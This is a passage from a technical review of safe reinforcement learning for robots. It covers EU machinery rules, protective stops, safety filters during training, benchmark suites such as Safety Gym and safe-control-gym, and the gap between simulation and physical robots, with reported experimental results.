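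China is considering mandatory rules for humanoids. Its industry ministry is consulting from 3 to 9 December 2026 on plans for national standards, including standards on humanoids' mechanical, electrical and ethical safety (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). The plans precede the standards, so they do not yet give engineers limits to use.

### European rules for learned safety functions

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has special rules for safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An outside body has to assess such components before manufacturers can sell them, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*.

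The rule favours the engineers' design. If a learned policy drives the cart and a conventional scanner stops it, machine learning performs no safety function, so the requirement for outside assessment does not apply. It may apply to the forklift in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), where an AI system detects people and triggers the emergency brake. In this fictional example, the system fails to recognize a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes.

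The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a certification company, applies the term even to reinforcement learning policies whose parameters no longer change after training. This interpretation is not binding, but if it prevails, most learned safety components will need outside assessment.

Some rules apply to self-evolving control systems even if they perform no safety function. The machine must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while the machine learns. The cart could therefore learn a faster route, but not an unsafely short separation distance. Machines built specially for research and temporary laboratory use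 are exempt from the regulation.

The AI Act, the EU's general AI law, would have directly imposed duties such as data governance on AI safety components in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery from that regime and requires the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani, writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, object that workers lack AI-specific safeguards in the meantime. However, the rules for AI in other regulated products start on the same date, and the Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving systems apply earlier. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act during the transition, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard, on quality management.

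### When a stop is dangerous

The most serious objection to protective stops is that some robots are safe only while they move or use power. A cart comes to rest when it cuts its motor and applies its brakes, but a drone that cuts its motors falls, and a humanoid may topple onto the person the stop was supposed to protect. The Machinery Regulation requires that nothing impede the stopping of moving parts and that no moving part fall. A balancing robot may be unable to meet both requirements.

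Engineers reply that a protective function can end in a different safe state. A drone can land and a humanoid can crouch before the motors switch off. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case involving an F-16, which could not simply stop either. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times normal gravity, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Like the backup in a Simplex architecture, it took control only when it predicted a crash.

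A response more complicated than stopping can also cause harm. Yang and colleagues describe a driverless taxi in San Francisco that misinterpreted a situation and pulled over when it should have stayed still, dragging a pedestrian across the street. An engineer who replaces stopping with another maneuver must be sure the robot can detect when that maneuver is safe.

For humanoids, the reply depends on a balance controller that keeps working in an emergency. If that controller is itself a neural network, the protective function again relies on a learned policy and loses the advantage of simple outside protection. Engineers can then keep people far enough away that the robot cannot hit them if it falls. A humanoid 1.7 m tall with the same speed and stopping performance as the cart at 1 m/s would need roughly 3.6 m of separation instead of 1.9 m. That distance is feasible in a fenced-off factory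 area but hardly in a kitchen.

### The cost in speed

Critics also object that outer limits make robots slow. Under the assumptions above, a cart that could drive at 4 m/s must stay 8.8 m from people, and many warehouse aisles are shorter than that. If it always drove at 0.25 m/s, a trip would take sixteen times as long as at 4 m/s.

Engineers reply that the speed limit can vary with distance. With someone 2 m away, the separation formula permits about 1.1 m/s, and the cart can speed up again when the person leaves. Better equipment can also reduce the required separation, by 54 cm at 2 m/s if the delay falls from 0.25 to 0.1 seconds. Force limiting can remove the need for separation and usually for a fence, although it restricts the robot's speed and mass. These measures help most where people only occasionally come near the robot, but a robot that hands tools to someone all day remains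 slow however well its policy has learned the task.

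## Whether safety must hold while the robot learns

Researchers agree that the finished robot should be safe but disagree about whether it must also be safe during training. Kim and colleagues see no need for safety during training in simulation, where crashes do no damage and the algorithm learns from them where the limits are.

Other researchers reply that a simulator may model the floor or the load incorrectly, so the robot has to keep learning on the hardware, where any exploratory command can do damage. They also argue that filtering during training improves the finished policy. Engineers often add a safety filter at deployment, and a policy trained without one may work badly with it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes the typical symptom, chattering, in which the policy repeatedly commands actions that would cross a limit, the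 filter overrides them, and the robot jerks back and forth.

### Where the filter can go

| Arrangement | Command executed in training | What the algorithm learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only at deployment | The policy's own | The true effect of that command |
| Filter as part of the environment | The filtered one | The policy's command, paired with the effect of the filtered one |
| The same, with a penalty for corrections | The filtered one | As above, with less reward the more the filter changes the command |
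| Filter as part of the policy | The filtered one | The filtered command and the filter's derivative |

In the earlier example, the cart is 4 m from the wall and moving at 3 m/s, and the barrier filter permits an acceleration of at most −0.83 m/s². A policy trained without the filter may have learned to accelerate here and brake hard later. Once an engineer adds the filter, the cart brakes instead and enters states that were rare in training.

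If the filter is part of the environment, the algorithm records that the policy proposed 1 m/s² and that the cart then slowed down. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that algorithms that learn only from the current policy's data must record the proposed command. Algorithms that can reuse other data may record the filtered command instead, as if an expert had chosen it. A filter can protect only runs that start in a recoverable state, so the researchers also draw random starting states until the filter finds one with a safe plan.

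### Why the learning signal can vanish

A filter maps many different proposals to the same safe command. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). For the cart, proposals of 1, 0.5 and 0 m/s² all become −0.83 m/s², so they lead to the same next state and reward.

Many algorithms train a critic, a network that predicts the future reward of each command, and shift the policy's command in the direction that raises the prediction. With the filter in the environment, a perfect critic gives every proposal above −0.83 m/s² the same value. It therefore does not shift a policy that proposes accelerating at 1 m/s² toward braking, even if braking at 1.2 m/s² would earn more reward.

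With the filter in the policy, the critic judges only safe commands, but the algorithm has to differentiate through the filter. If u is the proposal, ũ the filtered command, q the critic's prediction and θ the policy's parameters, the update follows

(dq/dũ) · (dũ/du) · (du/dθ).

The middle factor is 1 if the filter leaves the cart's command unchanged and 0 if it intervenes, so the gradient is zero whenever the filter intervenes. For a robot with several motors, an intervention removes only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary of the safe commands, or more where several constraints meet.

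Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return, or total reward, is the same in both arrangements. They expect learning to work less well with the filter in the policy, because the zero in the formula is exact, whereas in the other arrangement an imperfect critic may still have some slope where it should be flat. The difference disappears for algorithms such as A2C, which choose commands at random and whose critic evaluates only states. These algorithms make a proposal more or less likely according to what followed it and never differentiate the filter, so both arrangements produce identical updates.

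The usual remedy is to subtract w(u − ũ)² from the reward, where u is the proposed command, ũ is the filtered command and w is a chosen weight. With w = 1, the cart loses 3.4 for proposing 1 m/s² but only 0.7 for proposing 0, which encourages the policy to move towards braking. But the penalty also changes the goal, and can keep the robot away from a boundary even when the best safe route runs along it. For a filter inside the policy, the algorithm can apply the penalty directly to each update, but this acts only on the present command and stops at the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a second critic that predicts all future penalties.

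They tested these versions in four simulated tasks, training each version seven times. The table gives average returns for TD3, an algorithm whose policy always gives the same command in the same state. Values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With the better remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
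| Stabilizing a quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigating around obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Managing a building's energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse in three tasks, partly because several training runs never converged. With the better remedy, it matched or beat putting the filter in the environment, but training took roughly 4 to 12 times as long. The columns with remedies somewhat overstate performance because they show the best of four penalty weights. A poor weight can lower the return substantially. On the pendulum, raising w from 0.1 to 2 in the environment version reduced it from −13.2 to −45.5.

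### Whether filtering costs performance

Mestres and colleagues object that filters do not directly address how to optimize a policy under safety constraints. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that with an ideal filter, the policy can be optimized without those constraints. Such a filter blocks only commands that lead out of the largest invariant set, so it leaves safe policies unchanged and makes all others safe. The best policy with the filter therefore achieves the same return as the best safe policy.

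The theorem assumes that every run starts in the safe set and that the filter stays on after training. It concerns the final result, not the speed of learning, so it does not contradict the finding about vanishing gradients. It also doesn't cover the cart's barrier filter, which blocks an acceleration of 1 m/s² even though the cart could accelerate that much and still stay safe.

Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car to reach a goal between pillars and to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. A filter checked by simulation whether the car could still stop. With this filter, the car violated no constraint in five training runs per task, and its final return matched or exceeded that of two methods without a filter. It also learned much faster on the circle, where unfiltered exploration often leads into the wall. The researchers had trained the filter's fallback maneuver in the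 simulator beforehand, and the violation count does not include that training.

### Fewer steps, but slower ones

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies to fly a simulated Crazyflie drone through a figure eight in five seconds. They used a predictive safety filter and trained each version five times. The highest possible return was 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
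|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, safe starts, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, safe starts, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

Adding the filter reduced the ordinary policy's return by 10%. Some loss was unavoidable because the permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure eight. Among the filtered flights, training with the filter gave returns 7% higher than ordinary training but only 2% higher than training with the simple violation penalty, and individual returns varied by more than that. The penalty also removed most of the chattering. The remaining 0.22% of violations occurred because the researchers had softened the filter's constraints so it could always find a solution.

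The gain in sample efficiency was larger. Policies trained with the filter and safe starts needed 2.5 times fewer steps than ordinary training to reach a return of 200. But each step with all the modifications took five times as long to compute, so reaching that return in this simulator would take about twice as long. Needing fewer steps would matter more on a physical drone, where flying time is scarce.

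The researchers then trained policies in a more detailed simulator and flew each one five times on a physical Crazyflie, always with the filter on. Out of a possible return of 375, the policies earned 263.5 with ordinary training, 311.7 with a violation penalty and 316.1 with the filter. The filter's model had a largest measured error of 0.127, but the researchers treated errors above 0.052 as outliers and did not design the filter to handle them, so its guarantee does not cover them.

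### Taking the filter away

A policy can come to depend on its filter. In the drone simulations, removing the filter cut the return of the policy with a correction weight of 1 from 214 to 31. With a weight of 10, removing the filter did not change the return, but the drone still violated constraints. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, want to do without it on humanoids, whose state estimates are noisy and whose onboard computers have little time to spare. They filter commands in simulation and add a safety term to the reward:

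min(ḣ + βh, 0) + exp(−‖u − ũ‖²/σ²) − 1.

Here ḣ is the rate at which the policy's own command would change the barrier function h, and σ sets how quickly the second part changes as the correction grows. Both parts are zero if the filter has nothing to correct. For the cart with σ = 0.5 m/s², the term is about −3.8 for a proposal of 1 m/s² and −2.2 for a proposal of 0. Nearly all of this difference comes from the first part, because the second levels off at −1 for large corrections.

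They tested policies in 1,000 random environments in which a point had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls.

| Used in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

A policy trained only with the filter did worse without it than a policy trained with no protection at all, presumably because it had never experienced the results of its mistakes. The safety reward accounts for almost all of the improvement, since the difference between 92.7% and 91.9% could be due to chance. The filter's contribution was clearer when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the dynamics (91.7% against 87.6%). Training made the policies safer, but even the best one failed in about one environment in fourteen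 without its filter.

On a physical Unitree G1, a policy trained this way steered around obstacles when the operator commanded it to move straight at them. Another policy climbed stairs with 30 cm risers, where a policy without the method's changes stumbled. The stair experiment does not isolate the barrier function's effect, because the successful policy was also trained with a different foot-lifting reward and a penalty on foot forces. Yang and colleagues report no success rate for the hardware.

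### Blending instead of switching

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, avoid the vanishing gradient by mixing the learned command with that of a safe controller, much as Guardrails does on the F-16:

ũ = (1 − λ)u + λu_safe, with λ = (exp(p(1 − m)) − 1)/(exp(p) − 1).

The margin m is 1 well inside the safe set and 0 at its boundary, where the safe controller takes over completely. The algorithm learns the sharpness p together with the policy. If the cart is at m = 0.5, the policy proposes 1 m/s², and the safe command is full braking, then p = 2 gives λ = 0.27 and an acceleration of 0.19 m/s², while p = 6 gives an acceleration of 0.86 m/s². The executed command changes with the proposal everywhere except at the boundary, so the algorithm still receives a gradient. Mixing also reduces random variation in the commands as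 the robot approaches danger.

Cao and colleagues compared their method, AutoSafe, with a Simplex filter that switches abruptly to the same kind of safe controller. AutoSafe had no violations in five training runs on each of four simulated tasks. Its advantage was largest on a three-dimensional quadrotor, where it scored 741, while the Simplex version scored 17.5 and averaged 50 violations. The Simplex version scored slightly higher when regulating blood glucose, and on a four-legged robot the difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

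Abrupt switching can hinder learning when the safe controller works against the task. In another experiment, the safe controller pulled a cart-pole towards the centre of its track, while the task was to balance it 10 or 20 cm from the centre. With abrupt switching, the number of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps and the critic's errors grew sharply. With blending, the policy gradually relied less on the safe controller.

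AutoSafe also learned on a physical cart-pole. A small onboard computer sent 50 commands per second while a workstation updated the policy. In three runs, the cart-pole improved its performance while staying safe. No other method ran on the same machine, so the test shows that blending can work on hardware but not that it works better than switching. The safe controller came from a model that engineers prepared beforehand.

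### An experiment that could settle it

If a simulator is good enough to produce the final policy, there is no need to prevent crashes during training. A policy trained without a safety filter can work badly when one is added later, but a well-chosen penalty for violations during training avoids most of this loss. In the drone flights, training with the filter improved the return by 20% over ordinary training but by only 1.4% over training with a violation penalty, a difference about as large as the variation between flights.

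The evidence favours filtering for a robot that learns on the hardware. Even with the best penalty, the simulated drone's policies violated limits in two thirds of their training steps, and violations that frequent would soon wreck a real machine. But none of these experiments tested whether the robot needed to learn on the hardware.

Researchers could test whether a robot needs to learn on hardware by flying small drones with a payload that their simulator did not include. The first group would fly a fixed policy trained with a violation penalty, and the second a fixed policy trained with a safety filter. The third would start from the second group's policy and keep learning in flight. All three would fly with the same filter, and the comparison would count the flying time spent on learning. Each group would need about 300 flights without a violation to show with 95% confidence that fewer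 than 1% of flights contain one. At 15 seconds per flight, that takes 75 minutes. If the third group earned no more reward than the others, learning on the hardware would be unnecessary for that task. If it earned clearly more and stayed within its safety limits, the filter would have made useful learning possible. A fourth group could learn without a filter in a netted arena, and its crashes would show how much damage the filter prevents.

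## What benchmark tasks measure

Most comparisons so far come from simulated tasks that each research group chose or built itself. Shared benchmarks let different groups test their algorithms on the same robots with the same limits. A policy can pass by one measure of safety and fail by another, so the choice of score matters as much as the choice of robot.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

OpenAI released a suite of tasks called Safety Gym in November 2019. The announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), emphasizes safety during learning and gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) describes the suite's three simulated robots: Point, which turns and drives on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. Depending on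 the task, the robot has to reach a series of goals, press the correct buttons or push a box to a target. The layout changes at the start of every run, so a policy cannot simply memorize a safe path.

The things to avoid include fragile vases, rigid pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and hazards, which are circles on the floor that do not block the robot. By default, the cost is 1 for every step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, so a step in which the robot brushes against a vase has the same cost as one in which it hits a pillar at full speed.

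For each algorithm, Ray and colleagues report the average reward per run, the average cost per run, and the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. The cost rate includes every violation while the robot learns. They acknowledge that a steady cost and large swings with the same average produce the same cost rate. In their experiments, runs last 1,000 steps and the average cost per run must not exceed 25.

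*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the suite with more robots, camera images and tasks such as running below a speed limit. In one set of tasks, two robot hands throw and catch a ball. One forefinger joint can bend 20 degrees to either side, but bending it more than 10 degrees counts as a violation. Ji and colleagues divide each algorithm's cost by the limit of 25, so a score of 1 or less is a pass.

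They also found that a score can depend heavily on the code. On a task in which the car presses buttons, the original implementation of the FOCOPS algorithm scored 6.02, and their own scored 1.21. The original also earned much more reward, so the two versions balanced reward and safety differently. Rankings can also change with the tasks. In Ray and colleagues' tests, Lagrangian methods stayed within the budget more reliably than constrained policy optimization (CPO), the opposite of what Achiam and colleagues had found two years earlier.

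### safe-control-gym

Safety Gym is of little use to control engineers because it does not supply equations of motion. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides them for a cart-pole and for a quadrotor that moves either only up and down or within a vertical plane. The suite now also includes a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions. The robot has to hold a position (stabilization) or follow a path such as a circle or a figure eight (tracking).

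For the quadrotor that only moves up and down, the equation is

z̈ = T/m − g,

where z̈ is the upward acceleration, T the thrust, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. A controller that believes the drone is 50% heavier than it is will apply a thrust of 1.5mg to hover, and the drone will accelerate upwards at half of g. Users can create such errors deliberately by changing the robot's mass or dimensions. They can also randomize its starting state, add noise to its measurements and commands, or push it with an outside force.

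Constraints can apply to states, commands or both. Yuan and colleagues report the tracking error, the amount of training data and the share of time spent violating constraints, and test how these results change under disturbances. Their cart-pole results show that robustness to one kind of disturbance is weak evidence of robustness to another. A policy trained with varying pole lengths handled unfamiliar lengths better than an ordinary policy. A policy trained against adversarial disturbances performed well with noisy commands but less well with unfamiliar pole lengths.

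### The early demonstrations

The suite's developers published their first demonstrations in 2021. In one, a simulated quadrotor had to reach a position without crossing a boundary, and its controllers used a model that overstated its mass by 50%. A linear predictive controller underestimated how strongly full thrust would lift the drone, which quickly crossed the boundary. Another predictive controller corrected the model with a Gaussian process fitted to 800 samples (80 seconds of data). It kept the drone within the boundary, with a margin proportional to the uncertainty of its predictions.

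The reinforcement learning algorithms each used more than nine hours of simulated data, about 400 times as much as the controller with a Gaussian process. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because the reinforcement learning algorithms balanced a cart-pole and started without a model, while the other controller controlled a quadrotor and started with one. When Yuan and colleagues ran both kinds of controller on the same tasks, the Gaussian process controller needed at most about a tenth of the data. They attribute most of this advantage to its initial model.

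In another demonstration, a predictive safety filter kept a cart-pole within limits that the learned policy alone would have exceeded. The developers wanted to show that one suite could support all these methods, and did not present the results as a ranking.

### Which criteria the tasks can test

| Criterion | Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium | safe-control-gym |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost (Level I) | Yes, as the standard score | Yes |
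| Probability of a violation (Level II) | Only if researchers count runs with a violation | Only if researchers count runs with a violation |
| Guaranteed satisfaction (Level III) | A violation can refute a guarantee, but there are no equations for a proof | A violation can refute a guarantee, and the equations allow a proof for the simulated robot |
| Safety during learning | Yes, through Safety Gym's cost rate | Yes, by comparing violations with the amount of training data |
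| Recovery | Not scored | Not scored |
| Caution under uncertainty | Only through unfamiliar layouts | Yes, through wrong models, noise and outside forces |

Safety Gym lacks a recovery score partly by design. Ray and colleagues share Dai's objection that some irreversible actions are good, although they consider reversibility a good rule of thumb for some robots. They also designed their legged robot, Doggo, so that even random commands should not make it fall over. The suite therefore provides little evidence about whether a legged robot can get up after a fall, which is one of the most practical questions about recovery.

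Penalizing every unsafe step gives the robot some incentive to leave a hazard quickly. But the total penalty is the same whether the robot enters a hazard once and takes 20 steps to get out or enters 20 times and leaves after one step each time. The stabilization task in safe-control-gym tests whether a robot can return to a resting point, but the standard scores do not record whether it can still recover after a violation.

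In all of these tasks, the designers specify the unsafe states in advance, unlike in some newer benchmarks for robot arms, where the hazard depends on context.

### A budget of 25 unsafe steps

Ray and colleagues first used the limit of 25 in their experiments. They leave the choice of threshold to the system's designer, but Ji and colleagues kept 25 as their pass mark.

This limit would be very permissive for a physical machine. If our cart receives 50 commands per second, a run of 1,000 steps lasts 20 seconds. A budget of 25 unsafe steps lets the cart spend an average of half a second per run past the line in front of the wall, or 90 seconds per hour of driving. Limiting the average to 0.01 unsafe steps per run, a budget 2,500 times smaller, would limit the probability of a violation to 1% per run.

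The two measures can diverge widely, as recent results on Safety-Gymnasium show. Kushwaha and Biron trained a simulated walker with a speed limit and a safety filter. It violated the limit in 2.4% of steps, which would be 24 violations in a full run of 1,000 steps and therefore a pass, but about 80% of its runs contained a violation. The two-legged runner HalfCheetah violated its limit in 28% of runs, even though the share of steps with a violation rounded to 0.0%.

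A generous violation budget is still useful for comparing algorithms. When violations are common, a few dozen runs can reveal which of two policies commits fewer, whereas a huge number of simulations is needed if violations occur once in ten thousand runs. Such a budget also suits hazards that represent areas a robot should preferably avoid. But staying within it does not show that a policy is safe enough for a robot that could injure someone with a single contact.

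The cost is also uninformative without the reward, because a robot can do well on many of these safety scores by standing still. On Doggo's tasks, one of the Lagrangian methods stayed close to the cost budget on average but earned almost no reward.

### Runs that end at the first violation

If a run stops at its first violation, as in safe-control-gym's early cart-pole demonstration, a violation budget directly limits the share of unsafe runs. But the simulator doesn't record what would have happened next, so a cart that would have crossed the line by a centimetre and rolled back gets the same score as one that would have continued into the wall.

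Ending a run early can also distort what the robot learns. In Yuan and colleagues' tracking tasks, the reward is the negative of a cost function, so it is never positive. If crossing a limit ended the run without a further penalty, a drone on course to receive a total reward of −50 over the rest of its run could improve its total by crossing the limit immediately. Their alternative reward for the cart-pole gives 1 point for every step with the pole upright. This avoids the problem because ending the run early always loses points.

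Measuring the depth of a violation provides some of the information missing from a count of unsafe steps, such as how large a safety margin to add. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) reports this depth for a policy that was trained in a simulator and then flew a physical quadrotor without further training. The drone reached all 12 goals. It stayed clear of obstacles on 11 of the 12 legs and intruded by at most 8 cm on the other. In 100 earlier flights in a more detailed simulator, the deepest intrusion was 9.7 cm. The paper suggests enlarging the obstacles by a corresponding margin during training.

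The severity of a violation depends on more than its depth, since moving 8 cm into a safety zone may be harmless but moving 1 cm into a person is not. A more complete score for the cart would also include its speed at the wall, how long it stayed past the line and whether it returned.

### Drones that started outside their limits

Kushwaha and Biron found in 2026 that safe-control-gym replaced users' quadrotor starting ranges with its own defaults without warning. As a result, about a third of the runs with the two-dimensional quadrotor and two thirds of those with the three-dimensional one began outside the angle limit.

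A policy cannot prevent a violation that exists before its first command. If the score includes the starting state, even a perfect policy for the three-dimensional drone has a violation in two thirds of its runs. This problem is hard to see in the share of unsafe steps. If a policy levels the drone within ten steps and then flies safely for the rest of a 500-step run, only about 1.3% of all steps are unsafe, which could be mistaken for a small flaw in the policy.

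The fault also makes tests of safety filters misleading, because a proof of invariance covers only runs that start inside the safe set. The affected runs unintentionally tested recovery, but the benchmark did not score them as recovery tests.

Another fault in the three-dimensional drone's default path was that its figure eight exceeded the speed limit in 41% of steps, so a drone could not both follow the path exactly and obey the limit. Researchers sometimes create such a conflict on purpose. Yuan and colleagues had a drone follow a path that extended beyond its limits to see how each controller would compromise. But researchers who do not know about the conflict may mistake good tracking for unsafe behavior or safe behavior for poor tracking.

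Kushwaha and Biron restored the configured ranges, started every run well inside the limits and shrank the figure eight to 70% of its size. They also corrected their learning algorithm and repeated every experiment from an earlier version of their study. The new version lists earlier claims that the corrected experiments do not support. The fault may also affect other groups' results, depending on the starting ranges their drones actually used.

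### Results on the corrected tasks

For each method and task, Kushwaha and Biron trained five policies and tested each in 50 simulated runs. The table gives their 2026 results for a reinforcement learning algorithm on its own, with a Lagrange multiplier, and with a safety filter. In each cell, the first figure is the share of steps that violate any limit. The second is the share of runs that violate a limit for which the filter has a barrier function.

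| Task | Ordinary | Lagrangian | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, stabilization | 1.5% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 3.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Cart-pole, tracking | 5.3% / 58.0% | 0.3% / 9.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| 2D quadrotor, stabilization | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| 2D quadrotor, tracking | 6.3% / 39.2% | 0.0% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| 3D quadrotor, stabilization | 7.0% / 2.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 6.3% / 0.0% |
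| 3D quadrotor, tracking | 12.2% / 2.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 12.6% / 0.0% |

The Lagrangian method was allowed to violate limits in up to 1% of steps. In cart-pole tracking, it stayed well below that, but nearly one run in ten contained a violation. The filter was clearly safer on this task. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, whether the filter was safer depends on which limits are counted, because it had barrier functions for only some of them.

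Stabilizing the two-dimensional quadrotor no longer distinguishes safe methods from unsafe ones, because even the ordinary algorithm had no violations and earned about the same reward as the other two. The task can still expose a serious error in a new method, but a perfect score is weak evidence of safety.

Disturbances make the cart-pole tasks much harder. When Kushwaha and Biron delayed each command by one step, at least 77% of cart-pole runs violated a limit with each of these methods. The filter's lack of violations in the table therefore depends on commands arriving on time.

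### A competition with physical drones

*A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition that used safe-control-gym to prepare controllers for a physical Crazyflie drone. The drone had to fly through a series of gates and stop at a target without hitting anything or leaving the arena. A controller received a gate's exact position only when the drone was less than half a metre away. Four simulated levels added uncertainty about the drone's mass and the positions of gates and obstacles, and a fifth level used the physical drone.

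The safety rule was much stricter than a cost budget, because the drone failed the task after a single collision or constraint violation. But the judges applied the rule only to the last run at each level, so a controller could violate constraints in earlier runs, and learn from those runs, without failing.

The winning team used no machine learning. It planned smooth paths around the obstacles and adjusted them when the exact position of a gate became known. The runner-up used predictive control without any training, and the third-place team used a small neural network to estimate the drone's mass. The winners chose conventional planning because the organizers specified the range and probabilities of the possible positions. The result is good evidence that planning works when engineers can describe the uncertainty well, but it does not show how the methods compare when engineers cannot.

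In 100 simulated runs at the hardest level with the runner-up's controller, the drone collided in 2% and violated constraints in 4%. Most of the violations occurred because the drone had started too close to the edge of the arena.

The organizers compared ten simulated and ten physical flights for each of the three finalists. The paths were similar, and Teetaert and colleagues concluded that the controllers transferred well, especially in terms of safety. Ten flights are enough to reveal a controller that often fails, but too few to show that a failure rate is low. Even with no violations in ten flights, the upper 95% confidence limit on the probability of a violation would be about 26% per flight.

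## Whether a guarantee obtained in simulation holds on the robot

Many of the learned policies described so far were trained in a simulator, and some, including the humanoid and drone policies of Mestres and colleagues, then ran on physical robots without further training. But a proof or violation rate obtained in simulation applies only to the simulated robot. Extending it to the physical robot requires either a bound on how much the two differ or evidence from the physical robot.

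### Where the gap comes from

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference in the reward that one policy earns in the two. No simulator is perfect, but a policy that tolerates the differences can still transfer well. For a safety constraint, we have to compare the policy's expected cost in simulation with that on the robot, and only a higher cost on the robot is dangerous.

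The table lists common sources of the reality gap from their survey, each with a possible effect on the cart.

| Source | What simulators tend to simplify or omit | Possible effect on the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Materials deform, and friction changes with speed | The wheels slip under full braking |
| Motors and battery | Motors respond late, and their torque falls with the battery's voltage | Braking starts late or is too weak |
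| Parameters | Mass and friction are hard to measure and change with wear | The stopping distance is longer than expected |
| Sensing | Measurements are noisy and arrive late | The cart is closer to the wall than it measures |
| Numerical integration | Motion is continuous, but simulators compute it in steps | Small errors add up over a long run |

*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) describes several of these problems for robot hands. Real motors exert different forces from simulated ones when given the same commands, and simplified simulation of contact keeps policies from learning to use touch well.

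Training makes small errors in the simulator matter more. If the cart earns more reward by arriving early, its policy learns to brake as late as it can without hitting the simulated wall. The real cart can then hit the wall if its brakes respond even a tenth of a second late. Aljalbout and colleagues also warn that a policy may do well in simulation only because it exploits the simulator's errors.

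*Physical AI* recommends identifying the gap between simulation and robot before changing anything, because errors in dynamics and errors in sensing need different remedies. Engineers can find errors in dynamics by sending the same sequence of commands to the simulator and the robot and comparing the responses. They can find errors in sensing by comparing sensor readings in matching states and measuring the total delay.

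### Why randomized simulators can understate the cost

Domain randomization trains a policy in many copies of a simulator, each with randomly chosen physical parameters such as friction or mass. The engineer chooses the range. With a safety budget d, the usual requirement is

E[ C_ξ(π) ] ≤ d,

where ξ stands for the random parameters, C_ξ(π) is the expected discounted cost of policy π in the copy with those parameters, and the average is over all copies.

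A policy can keep this average within the safety budget and still exceed the budget on the real robot. Suppose that the simulated carts brake at 1.5, 2 or 2.5 m/s² with equal probability, and that a policy leaves the cart past the line for three steps with the weakest brakes and never with the others. The average is one unsafe step per run, which meets a budget of one step. But if the real cart has the weakest brakes, it is past the line for three steps per run, three times the budget.

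*SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) proves that domain randomization can fail even if every simulator is close to reality. We can translate its three-state example to the cart. The cart chooses a fast or a slow approach, then stays permanently at one of two places a metre apart, one past the line and one short of it. Every step past the line earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1. Short of the line, both are 0. In every simulator, the cart ends up past the line with probability 52% after the fast approach and 50% after the slow one. On the real floor, the probabilities are 54% and 52%.

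With γ = 0.99, staying past the line from the second step onwards has a discounted cost of 99. Suppose the budget is 0.52 × 99, or about 51.5. The fast approach just meets it in every simulator and earns more reward, so training selects it. On the real floor, its cost is 0.54 × 99, or about 53.5, which is over budget. Only the slow approach is safe there, but no one could tell this from the simulators.

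Widening the range of parameters does not always help. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with a throttle parameter between 0.4 and 0.6 and then widened the range in steps to between 0.1 and 0.9. The car exceeded its cost budget in the test simulator with every range. The training simulator ignored the forces between tires and ground, which no throttle setting can reproduce.

### A bound on the real cost

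The next step is to bound how much lower the simulated cost can be than the real cost. Let V(x) be the expected discounted cost on the real robot from state x. Suppose a run follows the simulator for the first k steps and the real robot afterwards. Its expected cost equals the real cost when k = 0 and approaches the simulated cost as k grows.

Raising k by one replaces a single real transition with a simulated one. The rest of the run follows reality in both cases, so the expected cost changes only because the next state is different:

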